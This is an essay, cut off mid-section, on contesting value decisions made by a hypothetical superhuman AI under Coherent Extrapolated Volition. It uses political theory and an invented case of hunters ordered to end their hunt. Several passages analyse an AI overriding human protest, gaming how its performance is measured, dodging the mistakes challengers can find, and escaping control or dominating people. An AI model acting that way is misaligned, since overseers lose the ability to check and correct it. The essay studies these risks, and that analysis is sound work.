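# Challenging value decisions one cannot understand under superhuman AI

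## What is being decided, and what is a right of challenge?

A value settlement is a decision about which values a powerful AI will act on, and it binds people whether or not they took part in it. The idea comes from work on superhuman AI, meaning systems that would reason better than any person about anything relevant to the decision. Nobody has built a system that carries out such a settlement. In the best-known proposal, the designers specify a procedure rather than the values themselves, and the AI uses it to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

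A right of challenge is the power to have a decision reconsidered by someone who can change it. People can have this right without a share in making the decision, as when a householder appeals against a new road past her door without having sat on the council that approved it. People with no part in a value settlement could ask for at least this much. But the superior reasoning that justifies trusting the AI with the settlement may also make its reasons impossible for challengers to understand.

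### What the AI would work out

The proposal comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). He starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, guesses wrongly and asks for box A. A helper who knows the diamond is in box B but gives him box A has done what Fred said without helping him. Fred's decision is box A, but Yudkowsky calls box B his volition, because Fred would have chosen it had he known where the diamond was.

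In a second, harder version of the story, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and the question is what code a benevolent AI should have. To answer, he would need to learn new facts and skills, and to understand moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Even if he learned perfectly, this would take years, and the different people he might become along the way would probably write different programs. The Fred of today might not recognise any of them. He still has some relevant wishes. For example, he would not want a machine to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though he does not know what a solar system or a paperclip is.

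A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wished to be. The AI would compute it from a model of the person's mind, possibly from a complete readout of the brain. Yudkowsky calls this procedure the "dynamic" and leaves most of it unspecified. Under *coherent* extrapolated volition, the AI would apply the dynamic to all of humankind, also assuming that people "had grown up farther together", and would act where the resulting wishes agree strongly enough.

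The most contentious clause is the one about being the person one wishes to be. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI inspects Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve, that the stated reason is a rationalisation, and that Fred sincerely believes hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Few readers will object to that result, but the AI has set aside Fred's decision and his own account of why he made it, based on evidence he cannot inspect about his own mind.

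Yudkowsky grades extrapolations by three quantities, which he admits are ad hoc. Spread is unpredictability, as when tomorrow's wish for a banana depends on events that no computation can predict. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person's present self, and how firm the steps leading to it were. The grades of distance are as follows.

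| Grade | What the present self would make of the wish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ground zero | It is the person's actual decision | Fred asks for box A |
| Short distance | Ready agreement once someone explains it | Fred wants box B |
| Medium distance | Agreement only after long education and argument, when it comes to look obvious | Fred does not want to kill Steve |
| Long distance | No comprehension at all | Far-future selves prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today can grasp |

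Long distance is the hard case for a right of challenge. Yudkowsky describes a long-distance wish as "blankly incomprehensible" to the present self, rather than outrageous or annoying. People can object to a wish they find outrageous, but they have little to say for or against one they can't understand.

He gives such wishes only partial force. If our distant future selves had an 80% probability of attaching enormous value to cheesecake, he writes, that might not be a good reason to push people today to fill their lives with it, but it would probably be a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. In general, distance, muddle and spread should weaken "do this" much faster than they weaken "don't do that". This protects people less against incomprehensible prohibitions than against incomprehensible projects, because prohibitions keep more of their force.

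There is also a safeguard for when the extrapolation becomes too chaotic: a young AI is supposed to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. Yudkowsky says that spread and muddle add to the chaos. He does not mention distance there, so a wish that is firm, consistent and wholly beyond the understanding of the people it comes from could pass without triggering the safeguard.

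Yudkowsky would extrapolate a person's volition much less far when other people are the ones doing it. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thinks people are too bad at extrapolating, and too fond of meddling in others' lives for their own good, to go more than a short distance beyond what someone says they want. He holds that a superhuman AI calls for different precautions, including a Last Judge, a person who can veto the outcome as a whole. The everyday rule that Fred's protest is decisive does not carry over to such an AI, so a right of challenge would have to provide some of the protection that the rule gives between people.

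### Whose wishes count

The extrapolation base is the set of people whose wishes the AI extrapolates. In 2004, Yudkowsky's base was humankind. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, makes it "currently existing humans". Arbital's moral reason for such a wide base is that a builder who extrapolated only his friends would be treating everyone else badly. Its practical reason is that people who expect to disagree about the answer can often agree on the question, just as two physicists who disagree about the electron's mass can agree to let experiment decide. While nobody knows what the AI will conclude, Alice has no argument that would persuade Carol to extrapolate only Alice, so they may as well agree to include everyone.

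The practical reason applies only among people who need one another's agreement. A group of states with the money and machines to go ahead alone does not need Carol's agreement, so it has only the moral reason not to choose a narrower base.

An outsider is someone bound by a value settlement who was not in the extrapolation base or had no part in choosing it. Even if the base included all living humans, almost all of them would be outsiders, because they would have had no part in choosing the base, the dynamic or when to start. A person could be in the base without ever knowing it, since the AI consults a model of her mind. People not yet born would fall outside a base of currently existing humans.

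Membership in the base does confer weight. Under Yudkowsky's notion of coherence, a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60%. Arbital concludes that vegans need not seize control of the process to protect animals, because most people would have little to gain from hurting animals and a small but determined part of the base could block it. The animals themselves are outside the base, so they have no weight of their own and depend on whether somebody inside cares about them. Humans outside the base would be in the same position.

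The rule for combining wishes can matter as much as the base. One candidate is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which rival views bargain. In its original form, if they reach no deal, a lottery makes one participant dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives a few participants great bargaining power if they genuinely want to harm the rest. Suppose they are 1% of the population, and the hell they would create is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For everyone else, the lottery is then worth at best 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing, so the 1% can demand the whole future in return for a deal. In a note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky accepts the objection and adds that anyone who cannot reliably see the point is not smart enough to implement the proposal, "potentially including Eliezer". Cederborg found this fatal flaw in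 a seemingly fair rule by reasoning about the procedure, without seeing any of its output.

### Making decisions and contesting them

Philip Pettit, a political philosopher in the republican tradition, gives the fullest treatment of the distinction between having a share in a decision and having the power to challenge it. The tradition's main concern is domination. A person is dominated when someone else has a power to interfere in their choices that they do not control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of slaves whose kindly master mostly leaves them alone.

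In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, Pettit (2002) compares the people of a democracy to a newspaper's authors and editors. Collectively, they have authorial control because they generate laws and policies through elections. As individuals and groups, they have editorial control because they can complain, appeal and sue to get a law or policy amended or struck out. Elections guard against false negatives, where nobody proposes a policy that commonly accepted reasons would support, while contestation guards against false positives, where a policy appears to serve the common interest but actually serves a majority or a well-placed few.

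An editor has control even when she changes nothing. Pettit calls it virtual control when she lets a piece through that she could have stopped, and inhibitory control when writers censor themselves because they anticipate her reaction. She exercises interventional control only when she rejects or rewrites something. Editors also save themselves trouble by issuing guidelines in advance, and Pettit counts constitutional limits and duties to consult as the political counterpart of those guidelines. A right of challenge may therefore influence decisions before anybody uses it.

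In a value settlement, authorial control would be a say in choosing the extrapolation base, the dynamic and the rule for combining wishes. Editorial control would be the power to contest what the AI then decides. Outsiders have little or no authorial control, and a right of challenge is a claim to editorial control.

Editorial control needs certain things in place. Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Case for Depoliticising Government*, describes a "republic of reasons" that meets three conditions:

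- **A basis in reasons.** Those in power must justify what they do by considerations that people can openly acknowledge as common interests. A challenger can then argue that the reason on offer is not a consideration of that kind, or that it does not support the decision.
- **A channel for complaint.** People who want to contest a decision must have some way of putting that argument to the authorities.
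- **A forum that responds.** A court, a tribunal, a parliamentary committee or even a public gathering must be able to review the decision fairly and effectively.

Pettit (2004), in *Depoliticizing Democracy*, adds the requirement that the forum be distinct from the body that made the decision, because otherwise it would not really test the decision and no challenger would trust it. An AI that heard appeals against its own decisions would fail this requirement however well it reasoned.

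The Brazilian philosopher Barros (2023), in *O modelo de democracia contestatória de Philip Pettit*, counts four conditions where the 2001 paper has three, because he splits the demand for reasons in two. Citizens must have access to the reasons, and the reasons must rest on considerations with common support. The split is useful here because a government could publish its reasons in full to people who do not recognise them as reasons, or act on considerations everyone shares without disclosing them.

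Common support is the harder of the two requirements for outsiders. Barros reports that the political theorist Richard Bellamy doubts that common interests already exist for everyone to recognise and use to judge government. Bellamy also distrusts handing political conflicts to supposedly impartial experts, who have their own values and interests and often disagree. Pettit has a partial answer within a single country, since he expects shared considerations to emerge wherever electorates and parliaments debate. But an outsider and the people in the extrapolation base may never have debated anything together. They may therefore have no shared considerations on which to base a challenge, and someone would have to develop them.

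Other writers have extended contestation beyond citizens and their state. *Digital Domination*, by Aytac, applies Pettit's theory to social media companies. It stresses that contestation works through debate, in which citizens question whether a decision rests on proper considerations and must get a proper hearing. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* deals with AI firms, and its challengers are people outside the firm who are affected by its products, depend on them or have an interest in them. Its conditions for contestation are the capability to organise, a separation of powers, and access to alternative and independent information. The separation of powers resembles Pettit's independent forum. The other two conditions concern the challengers' own means. A people with a channel and a forum could still fail in their challenge if they were unable to organise or lacked such information.

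### Secret, opaque and incomprehensible reasoning

Debate requires the challenger to have access to the other side's reasons. Several different obstacles can prevent this, and complaints about AI often use the word "opacity" for all of them.

Reasoning is secret when someone withholds it, as when a lender scores applicants by a one-page formula that it refuses to publish. Publishing the formula would solve the problem completely, because any bookkeeper could then check the scores.

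An AI system is opaque when present tools cannot show how it reaches its outputs. For example, the makers of a neural network that examines X-rays might let anyone download it in full. The download is a very large set of numbers, and researchers can so far recover only part of what the network computes with them. Disclosing the numbers does not make the network less opaque, though better tools might.

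Reasoning is incomprehensible when people could not follow it even with full access. Chess offers a mild example. Computers have worked out perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces, and in some of these the quickest forced win takes more than 500 moves. Nothing is hidden or encoded, and anyone can look up the moves and check that each is legal. Yet strong players who go through such a win still cannot explain the purpose of long stretches of moves.

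A long-distance wish is incomprehensible in this sense. Enough teaching would bring a person round to a medium-distance wish, but that may take years, as it did for Fred. Whether somebody can follow a piece of reasoning therefore depends partly on how much time they have. If the decision takes effect next month, the person who has to live with it is no better placed than if the wish had been long-distance.

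These obstacles can also occur together. A company might keep secret a network that nobody could read, and whose conclusions nobody could follow even if they could read it. Ending the secrecy would then help somewhat but leave most of the problem unsolved.

### An invented case

The following case is invented, and no existing system resembles it. A group of wealthy states pays for a superhuman AI, whose value settlement extrapolates the wishes of only those states' adult citizens. The settlement also binds a fishing people of 4,000 who live outside those states and whose wishes were not included. The system orders them to end their yearly hunt. Its reasoning for the order runs to millions of steps, and it issues a two-page summary.

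The hunters are outsiders on both counts, since they are not in the base and did not choose it. They are further from the decision than Yudkowsky's scale can measure, because it covers only the distance between a person and that person's own extrapolated self. A citizen of a funding state who finds the order baffling can at least suppose that it follows from what he would want if he were better informed, but the hunters cannot, because nobody has worked out what they would want. Yudkowsky's discount on incomprehensible commands also helps them little, since the order is a prohibition.

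Including the hunters in the base would probably change little, because 4,000 people are only one in two million of the world's population of about eight billion. Under Yudkowsky's idea of coherence, a strong and settled wish counts for more than the number of people who hold it, but each hunter would still need a great deal of weight to alter the result. Being in the base would also give them no way to dispute the result afterwards.

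The length of the reasoning is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because the 4,000 can divide the reading. Suppose the reasoning has four million steps, each a plain sentence, and the states publish all of them. An equal share would be a thousand steps, which takes under three hours to read at ten seconds a step. Each reader might find nothing wrong with her thousand sentences, and still none of them might be able to say why the hunt has to stop.

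They have the two-page summary in common. It may be clear, and it may give considerations that the hunters respect, such as the suffering of the animals. But it leaves out nearly all the steps in the system's reasoning, so a hunter can refute the summary without refuting the reasoning, and the system can grant her point and keep its order. The summary partly meets the first of Pettit's three conditions. The hunters do not yet have the other two, which are a channel for complaint and a forum, independent of the system, that could change the order.

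## Is a right of challenge empty if its holder cannot follow the reasons?

Suppose the hunters acquire the two things they lacked, a channel for complaint and an independent tribunal that can cancel the order. When the tribunal calls on them to speak, they still do not know why the system wants the hunt to stop. One can argue from there that their right is worthless:

1. The holder of the right cannot follow the reasoning behind the decision.
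2. People who cannot follow the reasoning behind a decision cannot tell whether it is mistaken.
3. People who cannot tell whether a decision is mistaken cannot give a reviewer a good reason to change it.
4. A right of challenge has value only if its holder can give a reviewer such a reason.
5. So the right has no value.

The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks the right has some value must reject a premise.

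Following a piece of reasoning can take money as well as time, so the argument would apply to many decisions that involve no superhuman AI. Chomanski (2022) imagines a city whose charter requires a public consultation before any binding decision. The council advertises the meeting widely and admits everyone, but holds it somewhere reachable only by helicopter. He concludes that a government cannot call its decision comprehensible merely because citizens could understand it after paying for the necessary training. Few would pay, since one person's participation rarely changes a policy, and the poorest could not afford to.

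By that standard, most people already cannot follow much of what officials and experts decide for them. But people can sometimes detect a mistake without following the reasoning behind it. A patient who goes in for surgery on her left knee and wakes with a bandage on the right one has good grounds for complaint, even if she knows no medicine, because she can see from the result that something went wrong. The hunters are worse placed than the patient, since nothing they can see would show them that the hunt ought to go on.

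### Why the safeguards would fail together

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal minds. To examine what happens without that equality, he imagines a superhuman AI with a limited public role, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. Its powers have constitutional limits, human institutions can override or dissolve it, its mandate lapses unless they renew it, and it at least tries to do its job. A value settlement would be a harder case, because it need not be confined to one domain or ever lapse.

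Rost finds that three safeguards fail together, even in the milder case. Public reason, which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls, requires those in power to justify what they do by considerations that all reasonable citizens could assess and accept, but citizens cannot assess considerations they cannot follow. Accountability requires an institution to disclose what it does and why, and to answer questions before another body that can penalise it. A legislature that cannot follow the answers gains little from asking. Non-domination, in Pettit's sense, requires that people be able to contest the power they live under, which they cannot do effectively if they cannot tell when that power has gone wrong.

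Rost distinguishes this problem from ordinary difficulty. Few people would read a judge's 200-page opinion, but a diligent enough reader could follow it, because she and the judge have the same kind of mind. An AI that governs better than people because it can think in ways they cannot would lose that advantage if its designers limited it to reasoning people could follow.

In existing institutions, safeguards can make up for one another. A central bank may disclose little of its reasoning, for example, but legislators with economists on their staff can question its governors, compare inflation with the target and appoint new governors. Each of these checks depends on someone who can judge the bank's work independently. If an AI is so far ahead of people that nobody can judge its work, all such checks weaken at once.

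The tribunal would then be in the same position as the hunters. If a hunter hit on a sound objection, by luck or from local knowledge, the system would answer it at length, and the tribunal could not tell whether the answer was any good. A sound challenge can therefore fail because the reviewer cannot follow the reasoning.

Critics might object that Rost's framework guarantees the AI's failure. He takes his tests from democratic and republican theory, which already value reasons that citizens can understand, and applies them to an entity that he defines as far beyond human ability. Rost replies that when he applies the tests to existing institutions, central banks largely pass on accountability, while secret software that scores criminal defendants partly fails on legitimacy. He argues that all of them would fail if the framework were rigged. He also concedes that the framework has commitments,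 and he thinks the AI's failure reveals that they depend on an equality of mind that nobody had reason to question.

The mixed results show that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that the AI could have passed, because Rost defines a "radical" gap in ability as one large enough to stop the usual checks from working. His other reply is better, because it leaves a conditional finding that holds even if the charge is right. If nobody can evaluate a decision-maker, several protections that look separate will fail together. Whether anyone can evaluate a particular AI remains to be shown, and the answer may vary by decision. Rost says that his verdict on public reason would change if the obstacle turned out to be opacity, which better tools might remove.

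He treats the power to correct or shut down the AI separately, because the danger there is that a system able to get around its restraints might do so. Nobody has to follow four million steps to press a switch. A tribunal that could not evaluate anything might still be able to stop the order, but it would not know when it should.

### "You have already considered that"

Extrapolation lets the system answer an objection in a way no human official can. Suppose a citizen of one of the funding states, whose wishes the system did extrapolate, objects to the order against the hunt. The system can tell him that a version of himself who knew more and thought better has already considered his objection and rejected it. A better objection would not help him, because his extrapolated self would have considered it too.

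Yudkowsky comes close to endorsing this reply. Answering a question about people who disagree with the outcome, he calls arguing with one's own extrapolated volition silly, and also harmful because the person would be inventing arguments against a good answer they would otherwise have reached. He suggests that silence might be the AI's right response. He guesses that even showing people its reasoning would hurt them, since in his view they should work out their own philosophies instead of asking a machine for them.

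He also gives a reason to expect sincere objections to good outcomes. If people from 1800 could have seen the America of 2000, he writes, even most of those who wanted to abolish slavery would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. He thinks something about a much better future is bound to horrify people today, and he doubts that the past should have a veto over the future. The example shows that strong and widespread protest can be wrong. But abolitionists could have understood the argument for such marriages and lost the debate, so the example is weaker evidence about protests against decisions that nobody can explain.

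This is the opposite of Yudkowsky's rule for disagreements between people, under which Fred settles the matter by saying "I've heard the argument and I still disagree." That rule rests on human failings, which a superhuman AI need not share. Letting Fred have the final say may also kill him if a machine can carry out almost any instruction. In Yudkowsky's example, a genie explains to Fred that his wish is dangerous, Fred orders it to stop its insolent backtalk, and the genie grants the wish. Yudkowsky thinks giving Fred such a genie would be little better than shooting him.

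The genie story shows that a powerful AI should sometimes refuse to do what Fred asks. But the objecting citizen is asking the system not to do something, and the story doesn't show that it may act over his protest. The claim that a superhuman AI would be free of those human failings assumes that it works as its designers intended. A challenger may be disputing that assumption, and the system cannot settle the dispute by citing its own extrapolation.

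The reply is also weak evidence that an objection is unsound. Suppose people bring 1,000 objections, of which 20 are sound, and the system answers every one by saying that the challenger's better self has rejected it. Someone who hears this learns nothing about her own objection, which still has a 2% chance of being sound. She would learn something from the answer only if the system usually conceded sound objections. To find out whether it does, people would have to test it with objections whose merits they already knew.

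The reply would sometimes be false, because coherence does not require unanimity and a challenger's own extrapolated self may have been on the losing side. Yudkowsky mentions this possibility when he imagines himself disagreeing with the outcome. He writes that he might also have missed something or be an ornery man who would find fault with anything, or that the extrapolation might have gone wrong. He holds that the outcome has no moral authority and would not oblige him to change his opinions. He would therefore leave challengers free to go on disagreeing, but would not give them a way to act on their disagreement.

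A predicted protest could still influence the system's decisions. Yudkowsky wants the AI to search for outcomes that people would later regret and avoid them, so that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". This protects only people whose objections the system counts. Nobody has extrapolated what the hunters would want if they were wiser, so the system cannot truthfully tell them that their wiser selves agreed. It could run the extrapolation after they complained, but they could then ask why it consulted their wiser selves only to refute them, and not when making the decision.

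### Does better judgement confer authority?

Even if the system's judgement is better than anyone's, it may not follow that people ought to obey it. On the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception", as Rost describes it, an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people to comply with reasons that already apply to them. A ship's captain has reason to avoid the rocks with or without a local pilot, and he avoids them more reliably by steering as the pilot directs. He can do so without knowing the reason for each turn, but he needs to know how the pilot's other ships have fared.

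If Raz is right, people can detect a bad decision-maker without following its reasoning, so a challenge could rest on its record. Rost argues that a superhuman AI's record may be hard to judge, because its actions may change the world so much that nobody can say what would have happened without them, and because it may foresee how people will measure its performance and influence the measurements. It may even be the only one able to tell whether the measurements capture what people care about. In the hunt example, a long record of ended hunts would not show the hunters that the system decides well, because they and the system disagree about whether ending the hunt is a success, whereas everybody agrees that a shipwreck is a failure.

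David Estlund, a political philosopher, denies that superior knowledge gives anyone the right to rule. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, sets out the argument Estlund wants to resist: some outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure leads to them; some people know more than the rest about which outcomes those are; and procedures are therefore more likely to be legitimate if those people make the decisions. Estlund can grant that the experts know more and still reject the conclusion, because he holds that officials must be able to justify a procedure to the people subject to it in terms those people can understand.

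Danaher applies the same requirement to what he calls algocracy, meaning government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and limit how people can take part. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing both. He illustrates the loss with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm assigns each item to any shelf that has space. Workers can understand that this is efficient, but they cannot find anything without the algorithm's directions.

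Danaher does not think it is enough for citizens to know that a government algorithm generally works. If an algorithm identifies likely tax evaders, citizens must be able to scrutinise and criticise the factors it uses, though they need not understand every detail. Danaher sees three obstacles to building systems that would allow this. Companies and governments keep many algorithms secret, those that learn from data often provide no way to see why they produced a result, and engineers build new ones on top of old ones until no individual can follow the whole. None of these obstacles requires superhuman reasoning, so citizens could lose the ability to scrutinise public decisions well before anybody attempts a value settlement.

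Estlund's and Danaher's arguments allow the hunters to complain to the tribunal that the system claims authority over them without offering a justification they can assess. They can make this complaint precisely because they cannot follow the reasoning, so people who cannot detect a mistake may still have grounds for a challenge. But the complaint applies equally to every incomprehensible decision, good or bad, so a tribunal that always upheld it would abolish the system instead of correcting it.

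Other considerations might also outweigh the complaint. Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedures, and that algorithms can improve both. They may catch tax evaders whom overstretched officials miss, and careful designers might make them less biased than the officials. He would balance those gains against the loss of comprehension. Chomanski likewise prefers to treat a lack of comprehension as a prima facie reason to think a decision less legitimate, meaning a reason that can be outweighed. In his view, the hunters' complaint would put the burden of justification on the states behind the system, but the hunters might still lose.

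### Correcting errors and discipline

The argument that the right is empty also assumes that a challenge is worth having only if the challenger can give a good reason for changing the decision. But a right of challenge may serve four purposes: correcting errors, disciplining the decision-maker, preventing domination and recognising a person's standing. These purposes require different amounts of comprehension, and sometimes someone other than the challenger can provide it.

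Correcting errors is the purpose of challenge that requires the most understanding, because somebody has to find the mistake and the tribunal has to recognise it. But someone other than the holder of the right can find it, and the mistake may lie outside the reasoning. If the system assumes that the hunters kill 900 animals a year when they kill 90, the hunters can point this out without knowing how the system used the figure.

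Discipline depends on the chance that a challenge exposes bad work. Suppose the states that run the system would save $1 million by skipping a safety check but lose $50 million if a challenge revealed this. They would expect to gain only if the chance of exposure were below 2%. Challenges that nearly always fail can therefore still deter carelessness, as long as someone with the necessary skill, such as an auditor, occasionally succeeds. Pettit's inhibitory control works in the same way.

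The penalty in this example falls on the people who run the system. Rost doubts that penalties would work as well on the AI itself, because it might evade them and a legislature could not replace it as it replaces an official. A superhuman AI might also predict which mistakes challengers can find, and avoid only those. Challenges would then improve only the part of its work that people can check.

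### Domination by a friendly superintelligence

Preventing domination requires control over the powerful party. If the hunters could veto any order that bound them, the system could not dominate them by giving orders, even if they understood none of the reasoning. But without that understanding, they would block good orders along with bad ones. Where an order protected other people, the veto would give the hunters uncontrolled power over those people. This is a reason to prefer a right of challenge, which requires its holder to win an argument, but comprehension then matters again.

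Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, doubts that people could have real control over a superintelligence. He begins with a remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if we are lucky the computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". An AI that interfered in people's lives only for their own good would be like a benevolent dictator, whose subjects are free only as long as he allows it.

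For Sparrow, power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". Rulers must justify what they do in terms that citizens accept, and unconvinced citizens must be able to stop them, as a last resort by overthrowing them. A friendly AI might consult people and listen to their answers. But if it could defeat any attempt to limit its power, as the literature on superintelligence generally assumes, people who were unconvinced could not stop it. Sparrow allows that people might remain free alongside an AI that was unable, not merely unwilling, to act against human interests. He doubts that anyone could build one, and he adds that making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistakes it made about what those interests are.

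If Sparrow is right, the hunters' inability to understand is only part of their problem. They would be just as dominated by an order with a short, clear justification if they had no power to stop it.

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) tests Sparrow's argument by putting God in the place of the AI. He restates the argument in steps: we should want to be free; if so, we should not want anything to dominate us; and if so, we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. Each of Sparrow's reasons for the last step seems to apply to God as well. God's goodness would not give people control over him, and they could not overthrow him or meet him as equals. So anyone who accepts the argument should also want God not to exist. Many people, including some nonbelievers, would like him to exist, and Luck concludes that they must reject a premise.

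Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be completely free. He describes two futures in which a friendly AI gives humanity wonderful technology, and humans grow so decadent and fearful that they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. In the first, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates humanity in it. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while somebody is still able to interfere when interference is right. He compares this with parents, whose power over their children seems acceptable because removing it would deprive the children of more important things, such as adequate care.

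The comparison with God will not trouble readers who accept that God would be a tyrant. The two futures are more persuasive because they do not depend on religion. However, Luck tells his readers that the humans are planning an atrocity and that the AI is right to intervene. People living under a real AI might be unable to tell a rightful intervention from a wrongful one, and they could not simply suppose that the AI is perfectly good, as Luck does with God. He admits that he is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate us. His argument gives people a reason to accept some domination in principle, but they would still need a way to tell whether a particular AI deserved that power. Luck offers parents as a model, but other adults can judge how parents treat a child and can intervene.

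### Standing

Of the four purposes, recognising a person's standing requires the least comprehension. A father at the inquest into his son's death may not follow the pathologist's evidence, but a coroner who lets him ask questions treats him as someone who is owed an answer. Sparrow borrows Pettit's "eyeball test" for this kind of status, which is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow thinks nobody could pass the test with a superintelligence, because they would not be its equals.

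The hunters could pass it with the citizens of the funding states. Those citizens are their equals, who can explain in ordinary language why they paid for the system and why they left the hunters out. Rost reports a related demand from the philosopher Thomas Christiano, that institutions treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. The hunters can see whether the tribunal hears them on the same terms as it hears a citizen, even though they cannot inspect the system's reasoning to see whether it gave their interests equal weight. They would get little recognition from a tribunal that could never change anything, so even this purpose depends on the tribunal's power to change outcomes.

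### Understanding a decision and trusting its maker

People can have good reason to accept a decision they do not understand if they understand why its maker deserves their trust. The long chess endings that baffle strong players are an unusually clear example, because the method that found the moves is simple. A program starts from the checkmate positions and works backwards, one move at a time, until it has labelled every position a win, a loss or a draw. Anyone who understands this method has good reason to trust a move whose purpose they cannot see.

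Yudkowsky asks for something similar. He writes that he can imagine handing the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but he "would want there to be a comprehensible reason". He would leave that choice to people's medium-distance volitions, which they could come to accept through education. A person might then be able to learn why she should let her distant future self decide, even if she never understands what that self wants. Yudkowsky also reports a general safety rule for AI, which is to trust no system or moral principle until you have seen that it works better than you do.

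The hunters could therefore challenge the reasons for trusting the system rather than the four million steps. They could ask what evidence shows that it extrapolates anybody correctly, who has checked that evidence, and why a procedure that ignores their wishes should bind them. It is uncertain whether good answers exist. The chess program deserves trust because all players accept the same definition of checkmate, but the hunters and the funding states share no definition of a correct value settlement, and philosophers disagree about whether people should defer to others on moral questions at all.

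A reason for trust must also work for the person being asked to trust. The reason Yudkowsky wants starts from what a person would conclude after more education. This could satisfy a citizen of a funding state, because the system worked out what he would conclude. The system did not do this for the hunters, so they would need another reason, such as its record on matters they know well or a favourable report from inspectors they had chosen. If the states can offer no such reason, the hunters can complain to the tribunal, which can judge the complaint without following any of the reasoning behind the order.

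## What can be challenged without following the reasoning?

The tribunal could judge several other complaints without following the reasoning. The hunters could object that the system left them out of the extrapolation base, that it gets facts about them wrong, or that it didn't follow the procedure its builders announced. They could show that it treats similar people differently, or that its predictions have failed. They could also testify about how the order affects their lives.

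How much people have to prove depends on what they want the tribunal to do. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish two standards of evidence for contesting an algorithm's decision. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to justify a review. It meets the overturn standard if it justifies reversing the decision. Huang and Grote think a decision is contestable if people can get the information they need to meet the triggering standard. A hunter who cannot follow the reasoning will seldom get past the triggering standard by herself, and a review will help her only if the reviewers can find out something she could not.

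### Exclusion from the extrapolation base

To bring this complaint, a hunter needs to know how the states defined the base and that the definition excludes her. The base consists of the funding states' adult citizens, so she only needs that one-sentence definition and her own identity papers. If the states kept the definition secret, she could not bring the complaint, but they could solve that by publishing it.

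The system could answer that including 4,000 more people would have changed nothing, and it could rerun the extrapolation with the hunters included to prove this. That would be a good answer to the claim that the order is mistaken, but not to the claim that the hunters were entitled to a place. An official who turns away a voter wrongs her even if her candidate would have lost anyway.

Even if the hunters win, the tribunal may only tell the states to include them in the base, and the result could be the same order. The hunters must also explain why leaving them out was wrong, because every base leaves somebody out. Complaining that one had no say in choosing the base is even less useful for identifying bad decisions, since almost everyone alive could make that complaint.

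Exclusion from the extrapolation base is easier to correct before the system acts. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), which reviews proposals for making AI systems contestable, reports that Marco Almada wants people to be able to contest the hypotheses and design choices at each stage of a system's development. The extrapolation base is one such design choice, and anyone can understand it years before the system gives its first order. Once the system has acted on a settlement, changing the base could mean reopening everything it has done since.

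### False facts about the challenger

A person looking for a factual mistake must know what information the system has about her and whether it is true. In an example from Huang and Grote, a bank's automated system refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debts are too high for her income. The refusal might rest on a clerical error or old data. Huang and Grote argue that explaining the decision is an inefficient way to find such a mistake, and that the bank should instead show Aisha her record and ask whether it is correct.

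Suppose the system's record says that the hunters kill 900 animals a year, but they actually kill 90. The system could answer that the order would stand at either figure. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proposes letting people query a system with corrected information, and argues that a false fact is enough to overturn a decision if correcting it reverses the decision. The proof assumes that the system's reasoning is otherwise sound, but the paper points out that a decision-maker could deny this only by questioning its own model. So the hunters can use the system's reasoning against it without understanding any of it, by having the tribunal enter 90 and see whether the order changes.

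Some mistakes concern categories instead of figures. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an institution that counted an applicant's adult children as dependants. The system might likewise have the right number of animals but class the hunt as sport, when the hunters live on the meat.

The system could also reply that the hunters' own count is wrong, and it might be right, since it may have better records. A harder problem is that its beliefs about the hunters may be spread through a model of the world that nobody can read, rather than kept in a record. In that case, the hunters could not tell which beliefs to correct. They also cannot check what the system believes they would want if they were wiser, although they can check what it believes about their hunting.

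### Breach of the announced procedure

For this ground, a challenger needs to know what the builders promised and what they did. Suppose the states announced that the system would wait ninety days before enforcing any order, and that a Last Judge with a veto would approve the settlement. The hunters could prove that the first promise was broken by counting the days between an order and its enforcement. They could prove that the second was broken with a staff list showing that the post of Last Judge was vacant on the day the settlement took effect.

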